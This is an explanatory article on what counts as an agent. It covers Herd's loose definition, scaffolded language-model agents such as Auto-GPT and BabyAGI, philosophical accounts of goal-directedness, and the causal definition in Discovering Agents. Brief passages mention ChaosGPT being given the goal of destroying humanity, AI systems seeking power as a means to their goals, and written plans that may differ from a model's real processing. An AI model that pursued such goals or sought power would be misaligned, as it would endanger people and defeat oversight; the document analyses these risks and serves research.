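# Agency as the flexible pursuit of goals, and the formal definitions of an agent

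## The loose definition and the systems it was written for

In philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly something that acts to bring about a goal. People are the standard case, but animals, companies and some computer programs are candidates too. Researchers have never settled on one definition, and the proposals range from a few everyday words to theorems about causal diagrams. One of the shortest is Seth Herd's "loose definition of agency as things that flexibly pursue goals", from a footnote in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), a post about large language models (LLMs) on the forum LessWrong.

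Herd had spent about 23 years modelling human thought with neural networks before turning to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to aim at what people want from them. The post was a hurried list of ten predictions, and the footnote explained the coined word "agentized" in its title. Herd added that the loose definition is similar to "this more rigorous definition", linking to *Discovering Agents* (2022) by Kenton, Kumar, Farquhar and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind. *Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would adapt how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. Herd did not argue for the similarity in the footnote. Some months later, in *Steering subsystems* (2023), he restated the DeepMind definition as "a system that actively pursues goals", in contrast to one whose behaviour merely tended to achieve goals while its designers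 were building or training it.

### What a language model does alone

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given a prompt, it produces a fragment of a word, adds the fragment to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) calls such a model stateless, meaning that it maps prompts to responses and nothing carries over from one exchange to the next unless someone puts it into the new prompt.

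According to Herd, the goal in ordinary use belongs to the user, who writes a prompt, judges whether the answer is good enough, and tries a different prompt if it isn't. Psychologists call this kind of steering executive function, and Herd's follow-up post, *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), describes the user as the executive function of a bare model. He qualified this because models behave as if they were following goals and checking logic, and he thought they probably had some limited executive function themselves.

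Herd wrote in 2023 that a model alone gets a single pass at a decision and cannot stop to think first. Developers have since trained models such as o1 and R1 to reason step by step before answering, as Herd noted in a later comment under the first post. A bare model therefore differs less from an agentised one than it did in 2023, though it still cannot act on anything outside the conversation.

### The loop

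Herd mainly had two programs in mind. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, put Auto-GPT online on 30 March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The project's own description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, describes a program that chains together the "thoughts" of OpenAI's model GPT-4 to achieve whatever goal the user sets. It could search the web, store files and keep a memory. Yohei Nakajima, whose day job was running a venture capital firm, wrote the other program, BabyAGI. His notes for *babyagi* (2023) give its length as 140 lines, including 105 lines of code.

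Neither program involved training a new model. Each was a scaffold: ordinary software around an existing language model that supplies a loop, some tools and a memory. Suppose a user wants to know which of a city's libraries open on Sundays. A loop that combines the features of the two programs would run like this:

1. The user types a goal in English: list the library branches that open on Sundays and save the list to a file.
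2. The scaffold inserts that sentence into a ready-made prompt that asks for subtasks. The model returns three: find the library service's web page, note each branch's Sunday hours, write the file.
3. The scaffold takes the first subtask and prompts the model for an action. The model returns a line of text naming a tool, web search, and a query. The scaffold then runs the search, since the model itself only produces text.
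4. The scaffold pastes the search results into the next prompt and stores a copy for later retrieval. The model's next output is a summary: eight branches have Sunday hours, but the page is two years old.
5. The scaffold sends the model the goal, the latest result and the remaining subtasks, and asks for any new ones and a fresh order of priority. The model adds "find a current timetable" and places it ahead of writing the file.
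6. The scaffold asks the model whether the subtask is complete. On a "no" it goes round again, perhaps with a different query. On a "yes" it moves to the next subtask and returns to step 3.

In BabyAGI, three short functions perform steps 3 to 5. One carries out a task, one creates new tasks and one reorders the list. Nakajima called each function an "agent", although each is a prompt to a language model and some code to handle the reply. Herd described both programs as repeatedly checking their progress towards the top-level goal, which is a generous description of BabyAGI. Its loop is infinite, and none of the steps Nakajima lists tests whether the objective has been reached. The closest it comes to a check is reordering the tasks in light of the objective. Nakajima warned users that leaving it running could mean heavy use of OpenAI's service.

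Agentising a model leaves the model unchanged and gives the scaffold most of what the user used to do. The scaffold repeats the goal in prompts, retrieves earlier results, carries out actions and requests an evaluation of each attempt. The user still chooses the top-level goal. The LessWrong wiki entry *Language model cognitive architecture*, which Herd last edited in September 2024, describes the model as a "cognitive engine" and credits the other components with making the composite system goal-directed.

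Herd thought Auto-GPT's transcripts left little doubt that it was an agent by the loose definition, because they showed it pursuing goals. It set its own subgoals and, after a failure, would try a new approach without being told to. He also reported that it often got stuck in loops, wandered off the task, and had so far accomplished little of real use. These observations are better evidence that it pursued goals than that it did so flexibly, and they come from reading transcripts rather than from controlled tests.

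### Why it mattered for alignment

Herd was hopeful about these systems because they hold their goals in plain language. An agentised language model takes its top-level goal as an English sentence and writes out its plans in English, so a person can change the goal by editing the sentence and follow the plan by reading it. When developers train a system by reward alone, any aims it acquires are stored in millions of numbers that nobody can simply read. The user of an agentised model can also add further goals, such as avoiding harm or accepting correction, and Herd found GPT-4 surprisingly good at balancing several at once. He thought the practical advantage was even larger, because companies were likely to deploy such systems anyway and this kind of alignment would require little extra effort.

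Herd listed the gaps himself. Someone still has to choose a goal that would be good if a powerful system achieved it. He was horrified by one suggestion then in circulation, "reducing suffering", which a system might satisfy by producing a world with no humans. The system can also lose track of a goal among the subgoals derived from it, or the goal's meaning can shift if the system keeps learning. Training might produce an optimiser inside the model that has its own aims. The English transcript may also differ from the processing that generates it, so reading the plan may reveal less than it seems to.

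It is just as easy to give such a system a bad goal. Within days of Auto-GPT's release, somebody made ChaosGPT, a copy with the goal of destroying humanity and creating chaos. Herd judged it too stupid to get far but expected it to improve with every better model, and he predicted an internet full of such bots within a year. In the later comment he conceded that progress had been somewhat slower. Step-by-step reasoning had needed special training, and agents had struggled to parse web pages until they could use vision. Both the hope and the fear depend on such a system actually pursuing the goal someone typed.

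By December 2026, agents of this kind are consumer products. OpenAI (2026), in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes its "dots" as proactive assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities. In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI launched dots for Pro subscribers in September and opened them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). The steps resemble those of 2023, but one difference bears on Herd's argument. Nobody typed "get a refund on the television", so the system had to arrive at that goal from something more general.

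### Five terms

The formal definitions of an agent share a small vocabulary. An example from *Agency from a causal perspective* (2023), a later explainer on the causal approach, illustrates all of it. Mr Jones decides whether to turn on his sprinkler, and his decision affects how green his grass becomes.

The environment is everything outside the system that it acts on and observes. For Mr Jones it includes the lawn, the weather and the water supply. The boundary is partly a choice, since one could count the sprinkler as part of the environment or as part of a larger system made up of Mr Jones and his equipment.

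A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the system's action for each observation it might make. For example, "Water when the soil is dry and the forecast shows no rain" is a policy. A policy is written π(a | o), the probability of taking action a after observing o, and it covers even situations that never arise.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Suppose a green lawn is worth 10 to Mr Jones, a brown one is worth 0, and the bother of watering subtracts 1. If watering raises the chance of a green lawn from 50% to 90%, it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, compared with 0.5 × 10 = 5 for leaving the sprinkler off. In a wet week, when the lawn has an 85% chance of staying green without watering, leaving the sprinkler off has an expected utility of 8.5, which is higher than the 8 for watering.

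A causal model consists of variables, arrows that show which variables directly affect which others, and rules that specify how. Here, arrows run from rain and the sprinkler to soil moisture, and from soil moisture to the greenness of the grass. No arrow runs from greenness to rain, so painting the grass green would not affect whether it rains.

An intervention sets a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside to see what else changes. A neighbour who sees the sprinkler running can guess that the week has been dry, but not if she switched it on herself. She could intervene on a rule by turning the sprinkler head so that it waters only the pavement. If Mr Jones finds out and stops using the sprinkler, that suggests he was watering for the sake of the grass.

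Some of this vocabulary applies easily to Auto-GPT. Its environment is the web and the user's files, and its policy is whatever the model and scaffold together would do after each possible transcript. But nobody wrote a utility function for it. Its goal is an English sentence, which does not assign a number to every outcome.

### Three jobs for a definition

People use definitions for different purposes, which a comparison with heat may help to distinguish. A cook calls a pan "hot" to identify it as one that nobody should touch. A thermometer shows how hot each pan is. A physicist who wants to derive how fast a pan will cool needs temperature as an exact quantity in an equation, because the rest of the derivation depends on it.

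Regulators and researchers need to identify which systems are agents. *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) says that governing agents at all requires specifying what an agent is and is not. Others want to measure how agentic a system is. In *Steering subsystems*, Herd called agency "at least a spectrum", and Roman Leventov, commenting on *Discovering Agents*, objected that agency is more of a gradient than a yes-or-no property.

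The remaining use of a definition is as a premise in a proof. Kenton and colleagues use theirs this way, giving algorithms for finding the agents in a causal model and proving theorems about when the algorithms are correct. A definition that works in a proof may still be hard to use for identifying agents. When asked in the comments whether anyone could carry out the procedure on a real system, a co-author replied that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. On this view, the definition is valuable because the procedure could be carried out in principle, and because people using a formal language have to state their assumptions and inferences openly.

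Herd's footnote was clear enough for readers in April 2023 to see why Auto-GPT belonged in the discussion and GPT-4 in a chat window did not. It is much less clear whether the definition "things that flexibly pursue goals" can be used to classify harder cases, rank two systems by how much agency they have, or prove something about what an agent will do. Some of these uses may need one of the formal definitions instead.

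## What "goal", "pursuit" and "flexibly" mean

Whether Herd's definition covers a thermostat or an insect depends on how one reads its words. Philosophers, biologists and engineers debated most of the possible readings long before language models existed, usually because they wanted to distinguish a hunting animal from a falling stone.

### Goal

A thing's goal can mean a state it represents internally, a state its behaviour tends towards, or the purpose its maker had for it. These often coincide. A digital thermostat set to 20°C stores the number 20, the room returns to 20°C whenever it gets colder, and the manufacturer built the device to do this.

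Authors who define "goal" tend to choose one meaning. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, an article in theoretical biology, treats a goal as information embodied in a system and gives a thermostat's set point as an example. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?*, also about living things, calls a goal "the situation towards which the agent's action leads", so biologists can identify goals by watching how organisms act.

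In nature, the goal of a behaviour can differ from its function. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses freshwater plankton that rise and sink over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright had argued that their goal is steady light, since experimenters can test this with lamps, while the function of the behaviour is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks the real benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he accepts that the two can differ. The plankton respond to light, but they evolved to do so because of something that usually accompanies it.

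Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar distinction for AI between the objectives that developers designed or selected a system to do well at and the goals that the system itself has. For example, developers could build a program to accumulate power by trading shares, and it might do so very well without understanding how its trades affect society. Accumulating power would then be its design objective but not its own goal.

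A machine's own goal is probably not the purpose its maker had for it. Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness* that philosophers who base goal-directedness on how a system is organised tend to deny that the designer's intentions determine the system's goals. A machine that came together by accident could still home in on a target, and a weapon could home in on innocent people even if its designer never intended that. Appealing to the designer also explains one goal by another, because having an intention already involves having a goal.

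An agentised language model may have a different goal in each sense. Its scaffold stores an English sentence, and *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini) describes such systems as pursuing goals "stored in a human-readable format". The system's behaviour may tend towards a different outcome, as when Auto-GPT wandered off its task. The person who typed the sentence may have wanted something it doesn't mention, such as a list short enough to print. The stored sentence represents a goal to anyone who reads it, but it is the system's goal only if it affects what the system does. One could test this in the library example by changing "Sundays" to "Saturdays" and seeing whether the searches change. Herd's footnote doesn't specify which sense of "goal" applies.

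### Pursuit

A system can reach an end without pursuing it, as a river reaches the sea. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), illustrated the difference with Romeo and some iron filings. Filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card and never go round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another route. James concluded that the filings have a fixed path and reach the end only by accident, while the lover has a fixed end and can change his path indefinitely. He made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through a pail of water lodge beneath an upturned jar, but a frog in their position swims back down and explores until it gets out around the rim.

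James took this pattern, a fixed end with varying means, as the mark of a mind. Some of his own examples make that doubtful. If an experimenter puts acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot, and if that foot has been amputated, the frog will often use the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that a mere machine would only have waved the stump, just as pulling one trigger of a double-barrelled shotgun doesn't fire the other barrel. James reported their argument without endorsing it, and noted that the frog does sometimes just wave the stump. Physiologists now call the wiping a spinal reflex, so fairly simple machinery can apparently switch to a new means.

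Half a century later, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to define purpose in a way that could apply to machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their work to a wartime project in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between its present state and its goal. The resulting paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), gives a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a machine with a purpose of its own. It denies that a clock or a gun has one. A clock's designer had a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final condition, and someone can just as well fire a gun at random.

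Suppose a system corrects its state at each step by k times e, the gap between its state and its goal. The next gap is then (1 − k)e. With k = 0.5, a gap of 10 shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. With k = 2.5, the gap goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5, so the system overshoots by more each time and never reaches its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more as the glass approaches the mouth, until the water spills. The patient is plainly trying to drink, so it must be possible to pursue a goal without reaching it.

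Feedback during the act isn't necessary either. A frog strikes at a fly too quickly for any signal from the fly to correct the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed such strikes as purposeful behaviour without feedback, yet they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They partly reconciled these claims by saying that signals from the goal must direct the behaviour "at some time". They also defined "purposeful" loosely, as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked their paper, and Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950) that he seemed to object to almost everything in it.

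Animal psychologists have a stricter test of whether an animal acts because of an outcome. Okasha describes two criteria from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. To test the first, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food and then makes the food unattractive to it. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. To test the second, the experimenter changes which action produces the food and sees whether the animal can learn the change. Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria. Okasha considers the second too strict, because an animal might act from something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn which action causes which reward.

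Experiments like these are needed because observation alone can mislead. According to Okasha, experiments showed that the hunting spider *Portia* does not plan its routes, even though it seems to scan the ground and plan before setting off. It makes long detours around obstacles, losing sight of its prey on the way. At each moment it chooses its direction by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view, and the rule happens to take it along the most direct route.

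Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, add a requirement about how pursuit ends. On their account, the system must start an action in relation to a goal, adjust while carrying it out, and stop for a suitable reason, such as recognising success or coherently giving up. BabyAGI's endless loop would fail the last requirement. None of these accounts has become standard. Biehl's doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018), starts from the view that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. It formally defines entities, action and perception, but explicitly leaves goal pursuit undefined.

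### Persistence, plasticity and the marble

The best-known attempt to define goal-directed behaviour without mentioning minds comes from two twentieth-century philosophers of science, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel. It uses two conditions, which Tugby states roughly as follows:

- A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
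- A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if, when something disturbs it within a certain range, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course.

A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. A falcon satisfies both conditions because it can reach its prey from almost anywhere in a field and changes course when the prey runs. The human body also satisfies them when it keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%. The definition isn't circular, since neither condition contains the word "goal", and it is close to the ordinary meaning of "flexibly pursue".

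A marble in a bowl also seems to satisfy both conditions. It comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point on the side, and it rolls back if someone pushes it away. The mathematics is much the same as for the torpedo, because gravity pushes the marble back harder the further it is from the bottom. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem and contrasts a pendulum coming to rest with a woodpecker hunting for grubs.

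Nagel replied by adding a condition he called orthogonality. Roughly, the disturbance and the compensating change must be able to vary independently. No simple law makes the kidneys work harder when someone drinks a litre of water, so the body needs a mechanism that connects the two. With the marble, the distance from the bottom already fixes the force that pushes it back. Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure. He also argues that no version of this approach excludes the marble, picks out a single goal for each process, and allows for goals that a system never reaches.

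Bedau himself distinguishes the woodpecker from the pendulum by appealing to value, since grubs are good for a woodpecker but nothing is good or bad for a pendulum. This criterion makes a torpedo hard to classify, because hitting a ship does not benefit the torpedo.

The line may also be less sharp than everyone assumed. In *Intentions*, a page of *The Society of Mind*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky compares a rolling ball with Builder, a program that stacks blocks. When someone knocks the tower down, Builder rebuilds it, and when someone takes its blocks away, it takes them back. It seems to want a tower, but it only keeps finding blocks and putting them on top of other blocks. People who know this may think it isn't so different from the ball.

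Unreached goals cause a separate problem. Tugby takes an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole but no mouse comes out. The cat's actual behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it also fits the goal of catching a bird. The natural repair, that the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, is both too strict and too broad. It is too strict because the cat's owner might produce some salmon at that moment, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. It is too broad because the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it was not crouching there in the hope of cream. Adding "unless something gets in the way" doesn't help much, because it reduces the definition to the claim that the outcome would happen unless something stopped it.

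Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property of some systems, comparable to fragility in glass. On this view, the property explains what a system would do, and no list of statements about what it would do can replace it. He doesn't claim to have shown that every definition based on such statements must fail. But his examples give reason for caution about the definition in *Discovering Agents*, which also depends on what a system would do in different circumstances.

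Okasha suggests that if all goal-directed processes involve an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour, they have something real in common. The marble has no such state, and the cat could represent a mouse that never arrives. This seems the most promising reply to both problems, though it's hard to say what counts as a representation in something very simple. For example, it's controversial whether a tadpole's genes represent a frog.

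If no such common feature exists, Okasha thinks people may be projecting goals onto nature. People do this readily. In one series of experiments, year-old infants watched a circle on a screen jump over an obstacle to reach another shape. Once the obstacle was gone, they expected the circle to go straight there. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion about AI. After examining attempts to detect goals from behaviour and from a model's internal states, they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, by contrast, accepts that talk of goals can be useful shorthand and suggest new hypotheses, even where physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything. This kind of usefulness is central to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance".

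### Flexibly

The adverb in Herd's definition covers at least four abilities, and a system can have some without the others.

One kind of flexibility is finding new means when the old ones fail. Romeo has this ability, and Auto-GPT sometimes did too. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) treats something close to this as part of problem-solving in general, which requires a system to identify and initiate the plans and sub-goals that lead to a result.

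Recovering from a disturbance is less demanding, because more of the same action may be enough. When someone opens a window in winter, a thermostat keeps the boiler on for longer. The boiler is its only means of heating the room, and it couldn't find another if the boiler broke.

Systems differ in how wide a range of unfamiliar settings they can cope with. A system may recover from every disturbance its designers expected but fail when it meets one they didn't. Okasha points out that much animal behaviour is flexible only within narrow bounds, and that a clever experiment can often make an intelligent-looking animal seem rather dumb. A short demonstration reveals little about this ability, because the demonstrator chooses the settings.

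The last is accepting new goals, which is different from choosing them. A LessWrong comment, *Could you please clarify in which sense you use the word "agency"?*, points out that Auto-GPT sets itself problems but does not choose the highest-level ones. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* says that artificial systems with purposes of their own should change their actions and, when necessary, their goals.

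Flexibility about goals can work against persistence. Okasha notes that when an action fails, people sometimes try another means, sometimes change their goal, and sometimes give up. A person who gives up a hopeless plan is flexible in one sense but has stopped pursuing the goal, whereas a thermostat keeps the heating on even if the room never reaches the set temperature.

Herd called Auto-GPT an agent largely because it tried new approaches, so he seems to have had mainly that ability in mind. He doesn't say whether the other abilities are also necessary.

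### Ngo's six criteria

Ngo also treats flexibility as a part of agency, but it is only one of six abilities that he lists for a goal-directed system:

1. Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
2. Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
3. Consequentialism: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes.
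4. Scale: its choice takes account of effects that are far away or a long time off.
5. Coherence: it is internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
6. Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change instead of repeating the same behaviour.

Each of the six is a matter of degree. Ngo offers the list as a starting point and doesn't claim it's precise or complete. He thinks a calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigation system is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around traffic. Most animals have some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence.

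The list requires much more than the loose definition because Ngo was asking only which AI systems would seek power as a means to their other goals. Such a system needs goals large enough for power to be useful, and it has to notice that power would help and act on this even when the results are extreme. A system that flexibly pursues the goal of tidying one folder has little reason to seek power. A high score on all six would not by itself make a system dangerous, since Ngo thinks a highly agentic AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to humans might never seek influence.

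The library agent from the first section easily qualifies under the loose definition but does rather badly on Ngo's list. The scaffold never prompts the model to compare its plan with others by their likely outcomes. The task is small in scale, since it might take a few minutes and concerns one city's libraries. If the agent drifts from its task, it lacks coherence, and nothing in the loop requires it to understand its own place in the world. It does best on flexibility, because it revises its plan as results come in. Newer assistants with ongoing responsibilities would score higher on scale.

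### Six cases

The table applies the four senses of "flexibly" to six cases that people often use to test definitions of agency.

| Case | New means | Recovery from disturbance | Unfamiliar settings | New goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | No | Yes, it rolls back | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Hardly | One number on a dial |
| Digger wasp | Seldom | Yes, it fetches prey that has moved | Poor | No |
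| Chess program | Yes, on the board | Yes, it recalculates after a surprise | New positions but not new games | No |
| Person | Yes | Usually | Often | Yes |
| Agentised language model | Often | Unreliable | A wide range of tasks | Any goal in English |

A person is an agent on every reading of these terms. The marble is not an agent, but it would count as one if any tendency were a goal and any recovery were flexibility. To exclude it, a definition has to require either an inner representation of the goal or the use of new means to reach it.

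The thermostat has a stored goal, which its owner can change. It is an agent if flexibility requires only recovery from disturbances, but not if flexibility requires finding new ways to reach the goal. If an electrician connected it to a cooler by mistake, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. The causal definition in *Discovering Agents* depends on how a system responds to changes of this kind.

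The digger wasp is the standard example of behaviour that looks intelligent until someone interferes. It drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a little way off during the inspection. The wasp brought it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again, and it did this about forty times in a row. It reliably recovered from the disturbance but never changed its method. Fabre also found another colony whose wasps skipped the inspection after two or three rounds, a result that retellings often leave out. Whether digger wasps pursue goals flexibly therefore depends on whether "flexibly" means recovering from disturbances or changing method, and to some extent on which colony is observed.

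After a person, a chess program is the clearest case of pursuit, because it chooses moves based on the positions it predicts they will lead to. When its opponent defends against one attack, it finds another. But it can do this only in chess, and it can't take on a new goal, even a closely related one like losing on purpose, unless a programmer changes it. When people disagree about whether it is an agent, it is usually because some focus on its ability to find new ways to reach its goal and others on its narrow range.

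The agentised language model has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It takes new goals more easily than anything else in the table except a person, and it can attempt many kinds of task. It is weakest at recovery, where the chess program and even the wasp are reliable. When Auto-GPT got stuck in a loop, it repeated itself much as the wasp does with its cricket. The agentised model fits the definition if "flexibly" means finding new means or accepting new goals, but it is a doubtful case if "flexibly" means recovering dependably.

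It is also uncertain whether the system "pursues" the goal in its prompt. Dickinson's first test could be adapted by telling the system halfway through that the user already has the list of libraries. If it kept searching, its behaviour would look more like the rat's habit than pursuit of that goal.

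## Agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had other effects

*Discovering Agents* uses a firm and a rock to distinguish agents from things that are good at something by accident. The firm may charge exactly the price that earns it the most profit, and the rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably charge a different price. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would flow past it.

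Under the causal definition, which generalises from the firm, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. This builds on Dennett's idea that agents do things for reasons. The firm picks a price because it expects that price to bring in profit. Anything that acts on such an expectation should act differently once it learns that the action has a different effect, whereas the rock has no expectation to revise.

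The definition was meant to help AI safety researchers, who draw diagrams of training set-ups to work out what a system will have an incentive to do. They have to mark some variables in these diagrams as an agent's decisions and others as its utilities. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask how anyone can know that such a diagram is accurate. Researchers had often assumed the markings were right, but with the causal definition an experiment could check them. The full paper gives two examples, a content recommender and a training method called actor-critic, in which an inaccurate diagram can make a system look safer than it is.

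### The mouse on the ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square the rest of the time. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

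If the mouse chooses right, it can reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or slip left and find the cheese there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Choosing right therefore succeeds 70% of the time, while choosing left succeeds 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30% of the time.

If an experimenter changes q from 0.9 to 0.1, the cheese is usually on the left. The two success rates swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. Changing the ice instead has the same effect. If p falls to 0.25, the mouse usually slides to the side it didn't choose, so it should set off to the left to arrive on the right.

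The advantage of going right over going left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with the original numbers. Its sign flips if only one of p and q crosses one half, but not if both do. An experimenter who always changed the ice and the cheese together might therefore see no change in the mouse's behaviour and wrongly conclude that it cared about neither. The experimenter has to change one thing at a time to find out what the mouse responds to.

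### Two layers of variables

An ordinary causal model of this situation has three variables in a chain. The mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. *Discovering Agents* calls these object-level variables and pairs each with a mechanism variable, which determines how the object-level variable depends on whatever affects it.

| Object-level variable | Its mechanism variable |
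|---|---|
| The mouse's choice, left or right | The mouse's decision rule |
| The mouse's position after moving | How slippery the ice is (p) |
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | Where the cheese tends to be (q) |

Every object-level variable must have exactly one mechanism. Arrows between object-level variables may not form a loop, but arrows between mechanisms may, because two players of a game can each adapt to the other's strategy.

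The difference between the layers is easiest to see if the mouse plays many rounds and adjusts its rule using only what happened in earlier ones. An object-level intervention changes a single round after the mouse has finished learning, for example by picking the mouse up and putting it down on the left, so the mouse can't prepare for it. A mechanism intervention changes every round from then on, for example by putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time. The mouse can notice this and adjust, and the experimenter can find its new rule by watching many rounds (strictly, infinitely many) after its behaviour has settled. Only mechanism interventions can reveal an agent, since the definition concerns what a system would do if it were aware of the change.

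Researchers who study causation usually assume that mechanisms are independent of each other. Altitude affects air temperature by the same physical law in every country, however many mountains the country has. A decision rule breaks this assumption because it responds to other mechanisms. In a diagram, agents therefore appear as arrows between mechanisms, pointing the opposite way from the object-level arrows. The mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese, but the mechanism for getting the cheese affects the mouse's decision rule. The paper compares this to researcher Scott Garrabrant's description of an agent as a way for the future to influence the past through the agent's model of the future.

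### Telling means from ends

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, though the mouse only wants the cheese. To separate the two, the experimenter uses a mechanism intervention that stops a variable from depending on the object-level variables feeding into it. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese by tossing a coin, regardless of where the mouse is standing. The mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so it has no reason to keep adjusting to the ice. This shows that the mouse cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

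The paper marks some arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W off from everything that W affects.
2. V's mechanism stops responding once the experimenter has cut V off from everything that V affects.

The first condition requires that W matter for its own sake, and the second requires that V adapt because of what V brings about. The arrow from the cheese mechanism to the mouse's rule meets both. It meets the first because nothing in the model lies downstream of the cheese, so the test has nothing to cut off. It meets the second because the mouse would have no reason to care which side the cheese was on if its choice had no effect on its position. The arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule fails the first condition,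 as the coin toss showed.

### From experiments to agents

One algorithm uses the results of interventions to draw the diagram, and a second labels the diagram. Together they work as follows:

1. Take each ordered pair of variables, including mechanisms. Hold every other variable fixed and change the first of the pair. If the distribution of the second changes under any setting of the rest, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
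2. Check that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism pointing to it and that no other arrows run between the layers. If this check fails, stop and report an error.
3. Test each arrow between two mechanisms against the two conditions above, and mark it as terminal if it meets both.
4. Label a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Every other variable is a matter of chance.
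5. Give the same colour to all decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect. Each colour stands for one agent.

The mouse's world has six variables and so 30 ordered pairs, seven of which produce arrows. Two arrows form the chain from choice to position to cheese, three connect each mechanism to its own variable, and two run from the mechanisms for the ice and the cheese to the mouse's rule. Only the arrow from the cheese mechanism is terminal, so the second algorithm labels the choice as a decision, the cheese as a utility and the position as chance, and finds one agent. In a model where X causes Y, Y causes Z and nobody chooses anything, no mechanism responds to any other, so the algorithm finds no agents.

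An agent in this sense is a group of decisions and utilities joined by terminal arrows. The procedure does not test for a body, a brain or a program.

### What the theorem proves

The paper proves that if a system satisfies five assumptions, the two algorithms label it perfectly, finding every decision, utility and agent and adding none that aren't there. In words, the assumptions are:

1. Agents are separate. If one links each agent's decisions to the utilities of its own that they affect, every resulting cluster contains all of one agent's decisions and utilities and nobody else's. It has at least one of each.
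2. Agents are perfectly rational. Whatever the mechanisms are, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation it could face, given what the others do.
3. Agents break ties consistently. If several decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have terminal arrows pointing into their mechanisms.
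5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its inputs in any deterministic way.

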